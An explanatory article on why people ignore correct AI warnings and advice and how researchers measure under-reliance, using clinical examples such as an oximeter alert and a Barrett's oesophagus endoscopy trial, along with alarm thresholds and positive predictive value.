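# When people dismiss correct AI warnings and advice

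## How a correct warning comes to be ignored

AI systems now warn and advise people at work and at home. Hospital software flags patients who may be getting worse, and security products raise alerts about possible break-ins. Many of these systems leave the decision to a person, who sometimes rejects or overlooks correct output. Researchers call this under-reliance. The opposite error, accepting wrong output, is over-reliance. A warning (or alert) is an unrequested signal that something may be wrong and may need action. Advice is a recommended answer or action, which the person may accept, change or reject.

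In a hypothetical case, a mother brings a four-month-old boy with a cough to a small rural clinic. A nurse attaches a pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in the blood, to his foot, and it reads 87%. The clinic's software combines the reading with the other findings and puts a red banner on his record recommending referral to hospital. The clinician prescribes an antibiotic and sends the family home. The reading is correct, and it is serious. *Hypoxaemia and risk of death among children*, a reanalysis of data from poorer countries, classes anything below 90% as severe and reports a raised risk of death even at 90 to 93%.

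Health workers also sometimes don't act on low readings from ordinary oximeters, which use no AI. *Prevalence of hypoxemia among sick children, aged under-five years, seeking healthcare* (Awasthi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) followed children at 53 rural facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Ninety had readings below 90%, and staff recommended referral for 42 of them. The national guideline called for urgent referral only if such a child also had a cough or difficult breathing. Staff referred 30 of the 55 who did. The researchers thought that staff might be trusting their own judgment over the device or deferring to the family's wishes, but they had not collected reasons.

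### The steps from warning to action

Distrust is only one explanation for what the clinician did. Psychologists who study product labels and road signs had worked out the others long before clinics had such software. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to notice the message, understand it, hold beliefs that fit with it and be motivated to comply before their behaviour changes. Mayhorn and Wogalter point out in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010) that a block at any stage can stop the process.

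In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor adapted the model to computer security. She added the possibilities that an attacker or a technical fault keeps the message from arriving and that the person cannot do what it asks. She meant it as a checklist, since people skip and repeat steps. Six steps are enough for the clinic.

| Step | How it could fail in the clinic | What would help |
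|---|---|---|
| Issued | The software raises an alert only below 85% | A different threshold |
| Seen | The banner is on a tab that the clinician never opens | An alert on the prescribing screen |
| Understood | The banner shows only "SpO2 87" | Plain words for the danger and the next step |
| Believed | The probe gave several false readings that week, and the clinician assumes another | A better probe, and a quick repeat reading |
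| Acted on | The hospital is four hours away and the family cannot pay | Transport, money, oxygen at the clinic |
| Acted on in time | The banner appears after the family has left | An alert during the consultation |

Only the fourth row describes distrust. A campaign to build confidence in the software would not help a clinician who never saw the banner.

Cranor cautions that designers easily miss cases where users fail to notice a warning, because the warning was on the screen as intended. She cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to encrypted websites never looked for the browser's lock icon. A warning's position matters a great deal. Wogalter and colleagues report an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were handling. But people gradually stop attending to a signal they see every day.

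To make a warning easy to understand, Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts: a signal word such as "danger", the hazard, its consequences, and what to do about it. Explicit wording such as "Severe lung injury can result" works better than a vague statement that one could be hurt. The instruction matters as much as the description, because a person can understand that something is wrong and still not know what to do.

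Whether people believe a warning depends partly on the system's record. People who have seen an indicator raise false warnings take it less seriously. Cranor notes that even experts may second-guess a warning and wrongly decide that the situation is safe.

The last two steps can fail even when the clinician does everything right. In Uttar Pradesh, the researchers followed up 40 of the 42 severely affected children whom staff had referred, and found that ten had reached a higher facility. Earlier Indian studies cited by Awasthi and colleagues attributed such failures to factors including lost earnings, other children at home and the absence of a male decision-maker. Among all the children whom staff referred, including those less severely affected, 13 had died by the follow-up call about a week later, six at home and one on the way.

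### Under-reliance, aversion and trust

Under-reliance means not following correct AI output, for whatever reason. It includes both a clinician who never saw a warning banner and one who saw it but dismissed it. Algorithm aversion is a narrower term for preferring human judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm performs at least as well.

Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term, described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A missing warning can mislead people in the same way as a wrong recommendation. If no warning banner appears, a clinician may pay less attention to a baby's blue lips.

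*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students made both errors on the same task. They looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid also gave a verdict on each slide. When students saw the aid's verdict first, they answered incorrectly 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers interpreted this as a tendency to over-rely on the aid. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the aid's verdict, and at the end chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had just learned that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own answers.

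Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of events. Their comparison cannot confirm this because the measure also changed, from errors on single slides to a single choice between relying on the aid and relying on oneself. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they chose as they did because they trusted the aid less than themselves. By their own account, then, participants who refused a better aid did not always do so out of distrust.

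Clinicians' trust in a system should match how reliable it is on the kind of case at hand, which is called calibrated trust. If the clinic's software does well with toddlers and badly with newborns, a clinician with calibrated trust relies on it for toddlers and checks it closely for newborns. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) argues that surgical training should aim for calibrated trust rather than try to raise surgeons' trust in AI. Calibrated trust should lead to appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

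### Correct warnings and reasonable doubts

A clinician often learns only later whether a warning was correct, and has to decide from the number on the screen, how the baby looks, and how the software has performed before. If the boy was pink, feeding well and kicking, and the signal was poor, it was reasonable to doubt the 87% even though it was right. Repeating the measurement would have been more reasonable still. A clinician who dismisses every warning without reading it will also often be right, but only by luck.

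In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) judged the alerts and the physicians' responses separately. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patient records behind 382 drug alerts at an emergency department in Seoul. The alerts came from fixed rules, not a learning system, and only 28 suited the patient's condition. Physicians overrode 355 of the 382, either going ahead with the order unchanged or soon entering it again. The reviewers found 340 of those overrides justified, but in the other 15 the physicians ignored a correct alert, which means they ignored more than half of the 28 correct alerts.

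Those figures do not give a rate for the whole hospital, because Park and colleagues deliberately sampled 20 medication alerts that physicians often overrode. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about the physicians' responses. They judged each response against the patient's condition, rather than against what a busy physician had reason to believe about an alert from a system that was right 7% of the time.

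Overriding alerts is harder to defend where a clinic has already filtered out the minor ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. It found that 338 of 496 overrides (68%) were appropriate in a sample from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often. The inappropriate overrides included some for drug combinations that could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

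A patient's later outcome is a poor guide to whether the warning was correct. In Uttar Pradesh, researchers later traced 200 low-oxygen children whom staff had not referred, and one had died. Of the 16 who were referred and reached a higher-level facility, five had died. Staff had probably referred the sickest children, and hospital care is unlikely to have caused the difference. Most of the unreferred children had readings of 90 to 93%, for which the guideline did not recommend urgent referral. Their recovery suggests that many could safely stay at home, but it does not show that the oximeter was wrong.

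### Meehl, and Parasuraman and Riley

The argument over when to overrule a formula is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared expert judgment with mechanical rules as ways of combining facts about a person into a forecast. About 20 studies had made this comparison by then. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did as well or better in all of them, once a statistical error was corrected in a study that had seemed to favour the clinicians. In one of the studies, counsellors predicted college grades after interviewing each student and reading a thick file. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and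 men's grades better.

A later count covered 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinician was clearly better in eight. In all three groups, the clinician often had more information than the formula. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the result holds when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and only average performance is scored. A clinic's referral decision can meet these conditions, but much of a doctor's daily work does not.

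Meehl also gave the standard example of a justified override. An equation predicts an 84% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody should stick with the equation in that case. Grove and Meehl accept this but deny that it justifies ordinary overrides. Clinicians and the formula score the same on cases where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with it, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not.

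They concede a gap in the argument. Some disagreements are deliberate exceptions and others are mere inconsistency, so the deliberate ones might still help, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. They advised making exceptions only for very strong reasons. The broken leg qualifies because anyone can verify the fact and its consequence is close to certain. An oximeter probe lying on the floor would also qualify, but a feeling that the baby looks fine would not.

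Meehl compared experts with formulas, whereas engineers dealt with operators who work alongside a machine and can ignore it or switch it off. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects human performance.

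Disuse is somewhat broader than under-reliance, since it includes a clinic that leaves its software switched off. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause, often because whoever set the alarm had not considered how rare the condition was. They argued that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator who ignores an alarm may be responding to a decision that someone else made years earlier. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists simpler causes. Operators may not realise that they can choose between automated and manual control, or they may misjudge the value of each.

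### Why this is a safety problem

When a person makes the final decision, an AI system's correct warning can prevent harm only if that person acts on it. This arrangement is common and often deliberate. At the Kenyan clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians must review a red alert before proceeding, but they still decide what to do. Strong, Rogers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight.

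Suppose software catches 90 of every 100 dangerous cases and staff act on half of its correct warnings, so 45 patients get help. Better software that catches 99 cases would raise that number to about 50. Getting staff to act on 80% of the original software's correct warnings would raise it to 72. A developer who reports only the software's accuracy would miss the larger gain.

Requiring staff to obey every alert would not solve the problem, because they are also there to stop the system's mistakes. Engineers also can't assume that software tuned on its own will perform well with an operator. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an analysis of a monitoring task in which the alarm setting that was best for the machine alone was not best for the machine and operator together.

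Sometimes it is better to take the decision away from the user. Early anti-virus programs asked users what to do about each infected file, but Cranor observed that by 2008 many programs quarantined the file without asking. A clinic cannot do the same with a referral, which needs a willing family, a vehicle and a hospital bed. It is hard to tell from existing research how often patients' health suffers because such warnings fail. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare and found that most measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients.

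## How to measure whether people use advice well

To judge whether someone used advice well, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone, what the AI advised, and what the right answer was. The easiest measures leave out at least one of these.

### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. But trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option on offer, or trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation that looks wrong.

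People's ratings of their own reliance partly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the system followed its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation. Even ratings that perfectly predicted how much advice people accept would not show whether they accept the right advice.

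Ratings can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system. One group also saw which words had influenced the system. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people in that group switched 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group. Yet the two groups' average trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of seven.

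An agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It measures behaviour instead of opinion, but it also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first answer matches the advice. Some researchers therefore report a switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. This excludes cases of initial agreement but still doesn't measure who was right, so someone could have a switch rate of 50% by switching whenever the AI was wrong and never when it was right.

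### Answer, advice, answer again

The usual solution is a sequential design, in which the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Psychologists had already used this procedure to study how people take advice from each other. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each scored as right or wrong, each case has eight possible outcomes.

A trial with doctors shows how the counting works. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists had to decide whether each video showed neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it) and mark where they would take a sample. An AI system highlighted suspicious areas on the screen. Pathologists had already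 established the right answers from tissue samples.

The trial used 96 videos, but the published table of decisions covers only about half of them. *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists* (2024), the original report of the trial, reports that the endoscopists watched one set of videos first without the AI and then with it. They watched the other set with the AI first, so their first answers on that set were not unaided. The percentages in the original report imply that the first set held 47 videos. With 22 endoscopists, that makes 1,034 readings, which is the total in the later table.

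| First answer | AI | Final answer | Readings | What the endoscopist did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 86 | Accepted correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 154 | Rejected correct advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 50 | Rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Accepted wrong advice |
| Right | Right | Right | 629 | Kept a correct answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | Dropped a correct answer that the AI shared |
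| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 79 | Stayed wrong, as the AI was |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 5 | Found the right answer without the AI's help |

Schemmer and colleagues leave the last four rows out of their measures. In the 629 readings where the endoscopist and the AI were both right throughout, nobody can tell whether the endoscopist relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Those rows also show that agreement rates can overstate how much people rely on AI. The endoscopists' final answers matched the AI's, meaning both were right or both were wrong, in 814 readings (79%). But their first answers, given before they saw the AI's output, already matched it in 724 readings (70%).

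### The formulas and the Barrett's trial

Relative AI reliance covers the readings in which the endoscopist was first wrong and the AI was right:

Relative AI reliance = switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases first wrong with correct advice = 86 ÷ (86 + 154) = 86 ÷ 240 = 36%

Relative self-reliance covers the readings in which the endoscopist was first right and the AI was wrong:

Relative self-reliance = kept own correct answer ÷ all cases first right with wrong advice = 50 ÷ (50 + 20) = 50 ÷ 70 = 71%

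So the endoscopists turned down nearly two thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. Their correct readings still rose from 710 of the 1,034 (69%) without the AI to 770 (74%) with it. The AI alone was right on 880 (85%).

Roser and colleagues report the same decisions in ways that make the problem look smaller. Their main figure is that endoscopists disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases. That is 165 of all 1,034 readings, but in most of the 1,034 the endoscopist needed no correction. Their abstract also says that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. In the table, the 9% is 11 of the 122 decisions that endoscopists changed, and in all 11 the AI had supported the first answer. Endoscopists changed 31 of the 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, which is 4%.

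The endoscopists' survey answers would not have revealed the missed advice. Sixteen of the 22 completed the survey, rating the AI's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of five for videos without neoplasia and 3.4 for videos with it. Experts rated the system's usability excellent, and the others rated it good.

Some advice is a number, such as a risk or a dose, and people can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

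Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a clinician puts a child's risk of severe pneumonia at 20%, the software puts it at 60%, and the clinician settles on 30%. The weight of advice is the change in the clinician's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice, which here is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The formula doesn't work when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is zero. It also doesn't show whether the clinician was wise to change the estimate, so a researcher has to calculate the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice.

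### Telling good advice from bad

A person's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance must add up to more than 100% to show that they can tell good advice from bad. High relative AI reliance alone doesn't show this, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on it and 0% on relative self-reliance. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 50% on both. The total is about 100% whenever people accept advice without regard to its quality.

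The endoscopists' total was 107. When the advice contradicted them, they accepted it 36% of the time if it was correct and 29% of the time if it was wrong. Their final answers were right in 136 of the 310 disagreements. If they had accepted the same amount of advice at random, about 128 would have been right. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, especially because all the wrong advice came from seven videos.

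Relative AI reliance mixes together a person's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, called discrimination, and their readiness to accept advice of any quality, called the threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to cases where the person and the AI first disagree. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. H equals relative AI reliance, and F equals 100% minus relative self-reliance.

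Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination between correct and wrong advice. Someone who accepted 84% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice would have a d′ of about 2. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice. For the endoscopists, z(H) is −0.36 and z(F) is −0.57, which gives a d′ of 0.20 and a c of 0.46.

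The same calculation is possible for other studies. The figures for Schemmer and colleagues are for the group that saw no explanations.

| Who received the advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists in the Barrett's trial | 36% | 29% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Hotel review readers, Schemmer and colleagues | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| People in ten datasets, Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
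| Emergency physicians in Seoul | 46% | 4% | 1.7 | 0.92 |

Participants in a study by Schemmer and colleagues had a relative self-reliance of 72%, and they also rejected 70% of the correct advice. A general reluctance to change their answers explains both figures, though Schemmer and colleagues took the first as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

The ten datasets cover over 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. In these datasets, people were somewhat better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but they mostly kept their first answers.

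The last row uses the drug alerts from the previous section. Physicians overrode 93% of those alerts, but they did so selectively. The counts imply that they acted on 13 of the 28 correct alerts and only 14 of the other 354. They distinguished correct output from wrong output much better than the endoscopists did, though the comparison is rough because of how the researchers chose and judged the alerts.

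In the Barrett's trial, experts were more reluctant than the other endoscopists to accept contrary advice, but no better at telling whether it was correct. They accepted 16 of 57 correct pieces of contrary advice and 5 of 18 wrong ones, or 28% of each. The other endoscopists accepted 38% of the correct advice and 29% of the wrong advice. The experts' figure for wrong advice is very uncertain because it is based on only 18 pieces of advice.

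People who struggle to tell correct advice from incorrect advice need a different remedy from people who set too high a threshold for accepting it. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues studied, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people working alone managed 51%. Simply accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative with 88% accuracy, and the AI managed 84%. Accepting more advice would not have helped them unless they also became much better at choosing which advice to accept.

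### A test for blind deference

Suppose a hospital runs a campaign to get its endoscopists to trust the AI, and they start accepting 90% of all contrary advice, right or wrong. On the 47 videos, relative AI reliance would rise from 36% to 90%, and correct readings would rise from 770 to about 863. Both measures would improve even though the endoscopists would be deferring to the AI without distinguishing right advice from wrong. Relative self-reliance would reveal this by falling to 10%, which would bring the sum of the two reliance measures to 100%, the level that indicates no discrimination.

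Deferring to the AI would improve accuracy on these videos, because the AI was right in 240 of the 310 disagreements. It would stop helping if the hospital began to treat different patients or installed a worse version of the software. If the AI were instead wrong in 240 disagreements and right in 70, the endoscopists would start with 880 correct answers, and accepting 90% of contrary advice would cut that to about 727.

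Anyone testing a new display or training course needs to check whether acceptance of correct advice rises more than acceptance of wrong advice, which it often doesn't. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one (higher relative AI reliance) than people given explanations without examples. They were also less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong (lower relative self-reliance). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations slightly improved people's overall results, but their effect on whether people followed the advice was no different for correct and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they had helped people tell the two apart.

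### Different ways to count the same errors

Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, and found three definitions.

Ten of the studies took what the review calls the traditional view. They ignored the person's first answer and counted a wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI was right and as over-reliance if the AI was wrong. Another ten took the appropriateness view, Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and counted only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The remaining two took the dominance view, keeping all eight outcomes and assessing whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

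The choice can reverse a study's conclusion, as the Barrett's trial shows.

| View | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 165 of 880 readings with correct advice (19%) | 99 of 154 readings with wrong advice (64%) |
| Appropriateness | 154 of 240 disagreements with correct advice (64%) | 20 of 70 disagreements with wrong advice (29%) |

The traditional view implies that the endoscopists mainly trusted the AI too much, while the appropriateness view implies that they mainly trusted it too little. The appropriateness view is the better guide here, because in 79 of the 99 supposed cases of over-reliance the endoscopist was already wrong before seeing the AI's output, so the AI failed to correct the mistake but did not cause it.

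The dominance view also separates these cases, but its labels are confusing. If a person starts out wrong and accepts correct advice, the review's table of outcomes lists this as "beneficial over-reliance", although it is not over-reliance under the definitions used here.

Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 studies measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was plain accuracy, which does not distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. The review's appendix is an unreliable source for formulas because it inverts the one for weight of advice.

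### Comparison with an ideal user

In all three views, whether a decision counts as good depends on how it turned out. If a system is right 85% of the time and a user can't tell which cases it gets wrong, following it is sensible. Yet each time the user follows it and it is wrong, the decision counts as over-reliance. The same problem came up in the previous section, with warnings that people had good reason to doubt.

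Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal user instead. The ideal user sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given all of that. They pick the answer with the higher expected payoff. They still make mistakes, but only those that nobody with the same information could have avoided.

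The method compares four average scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better.
- R is the ideal user's score.
- Rₘ is the score of an ideal user who has to accept the same share of contrary advice as the real people did.
- B is the real people's score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that people could add by choosing well between their own answers and the AI's. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

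Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. Discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

The method gives a rough idea of what went wrong in the 310 disagreements in the Barrett's trial. An ideal user who could always see who was right would get all 310 correct. The endoscopists accepted contrary advice 106 times and got 136 right. An ideal user limited to accepting advice 106 times would choose only correct advice, keep the first answer in the other cases, and get 176 right. So of the endoscopists' 174 wrong answers, 134 were due to accepting too little advice and 40 to accepting the wrong advice.

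The endoscopists accepted so little of the advice that they had few chances to accept any that was wrong, so this does not mean that they judged it well.

The calculation also overstates how well an ideal user could do, since no one could tell who was right every time from a video and a highlighted area. Across all 96 videos, the highlighting stayed steady in 39 of the 47 cases where the AI correctly found neoplasia, but in only eight of its 14 false alarms. An ideal user would have used this clue and given steady highlighting more weight. When every case is different, researchers can't observe what the ideal user would have known, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower limit for the ideal score.

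Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, participants answered questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants accepted more advice than the ideal user would have, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. They suggested that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, rather than raise or lower their trust in general.

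In another of the experiments, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little from the participants' answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either does alone.

Because the method uses payoffs, it can also treat some mistakes as worse than others. A hospital could count a missed cancer as many times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, whereas relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance count the two mistakes equally.

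### Limits outside the laboratory

Experimenters choose how often the AI is wrong in the cases they show participants, and this affects the results. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI system that was 86% accurate, but showed participants a set of reviews on which it was wrong half the time. When the AI gave advice without explanations, participants' accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. We can infer little from this about how they would have done with a system that was right 86% of the time.

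Choosing cases this way has the advantage of providing enough wrong advice to study. The Barrett's trial did not pick videos for the AI's mistakes, so its figure for relative self-reliance rests on only seven videos. Its mix was still unusual because about half of the videos showed neoplasia. Endoscopists who rarely see neoplasia in routine check-ups might respond differently when the AI flags it.

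The sequential design can itself change behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up. It also differs from many real systems, which show their advice straight away. The evidence on whether the order matters is mixed. The camouflaged-soldier experiments in the previous section suggested that it might. But the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the advice straight away.

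When people see the advice from the start, researchers can compare them with a separate group that never sees it. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI on a case but only 30% of the advised group do, the advice led about a quarter of those who would have disagreed to agree instead. Berger and colleagues used this method for some of their datasets. The method gives only a group average, so researchers cannot tell which people changed their minds.

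A second look at a case can also change someone's mind without the AI's help. In the Barrett's trial, endoscopists changed their answers in 16 of the 724 readings where they and the AI had both been right or both been wrong. This suggests that a second look alone rarely changed answers, although people are probably less likely to reconsider an answer when the AI supports it.

In everyday work, people's first answers often go unrecorded, and the right answer may never be known. If nobody biopsies a patient, for example, there is no laboratory result to check the endoscopist's judgment against. Hospitals can ask experts to review a sample of cases, as the researchers in Seoul did, but this is slow and the experts may disagree. Counting responses is easier. The Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert still showing, but this count cannot separate justified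 refusals from mistakes.

Most of the evidence also comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mainly workers recruited online, and that seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. Most studies looked at one-off decisions, so they could not show how reliance changes as people get to know a system. The Barrett's trial did test doctors, but German regulations ruled out a trial with real patients, so the doctors watched recordings and could not move the endoscope for a closer look.

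Nearly all of these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong. But a chatbot's draft treatment plan may contain both good and bad recommendations, and a clinician may keep some and rewrite the rest. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure appropriate reliance on such output.

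## False alarms and the cost of responding

An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms when the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose software screens 10,000 patients, and 1% of them (100) are in danger. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. Its specificity is 95%, so it raises no alarm for 95% of the 9,900 safe patients but wrongly flags the other 5%, or 495. Staff see 585 warnings, of which only 15% are true. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

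PPV = true warnings ÷ all warnings = 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15%

Small changes to the software or the patients can move the figure a long way.

| What changes | True warnings | False warnings | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 10% of patients are in danger | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 0.1% of patients are in danger | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

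Cutting false alarms makes an alert much more likely to be right, but catching more of the dangerous cases barely helps. The last two rows describe the same software in different places. Nurses may find it right most of the time on a ward full of very sick patients but almost never at a village clinic. Sepsis alerts and browser warnings both have this problem.

People often overlook how rare a condition is when they judge a test result, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a group where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of women with a positive result have the disease, but many people, including physicians, mistake the sensitivity for that probability. The share of alarms that are real can be even smaller in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening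 and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

### The threshold for acting

A low PPV does not by itself make it reasonable to ignore a warning. That also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, given everything the person knows about the case. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true warning, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when:

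pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is twenty times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Staff should respond to warnings with a PPV of 15%, even though 85% of them are false. If C is one unit, responding to all 585 warnings brings 90 × 20 = 1,800 units of benefit, and subtracting 495 units for the false alarms leaves a net gain of 1,305. At the clinic where 0.1% of patients are in danger, the PPV is below the threshold, and responding to every warning results in a net loss of about 320 units. Staff there are right to ignore the warnings if they have no other information.

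The rule comes from medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H, which corresponds to C, is the harm of treating someone who is not ill. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives illustrative costs of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, and 5 for an unnecessary intervention. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%.

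B includes only the harm that acting would prevent, so a referral has little benefit if the family cannot reach the hospital, however ill the child is. C can rise with the number of alarms. One false alarm may take two minutes of a nurse's time, but the fiftieth that day may keep her from another patient. People may also weigh B and C differently. A patient who dreads unnecessary treatment might count C double, which would raise the threshold in the example to 9%.

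Many AI warnings predict an event, such as a blood clot, rather than detect an existing condition. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the usual formula can then count the event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. They propose treating when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug prevents half of all clots but seriously harms 1% of patients, and that harm is as bad as a clot, a doctor should prescribe it when the risk of a clot is above 2%.

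### Checking first

Staff can often make a quick check, such as repeating an oximeter reading, before deciding on a full response. Suppose a check has cost K and always reveals whether the warning is true. Checking and acting only on true warnings is worth pB − K on average. This is better than ignoring the warning when p is above K ÷ B, and better than acting at once when p is below 1 − K ÷ C. If B is twenty times C and K is a tenth of C, checking is the best option when p is between 0.5% and 90%.

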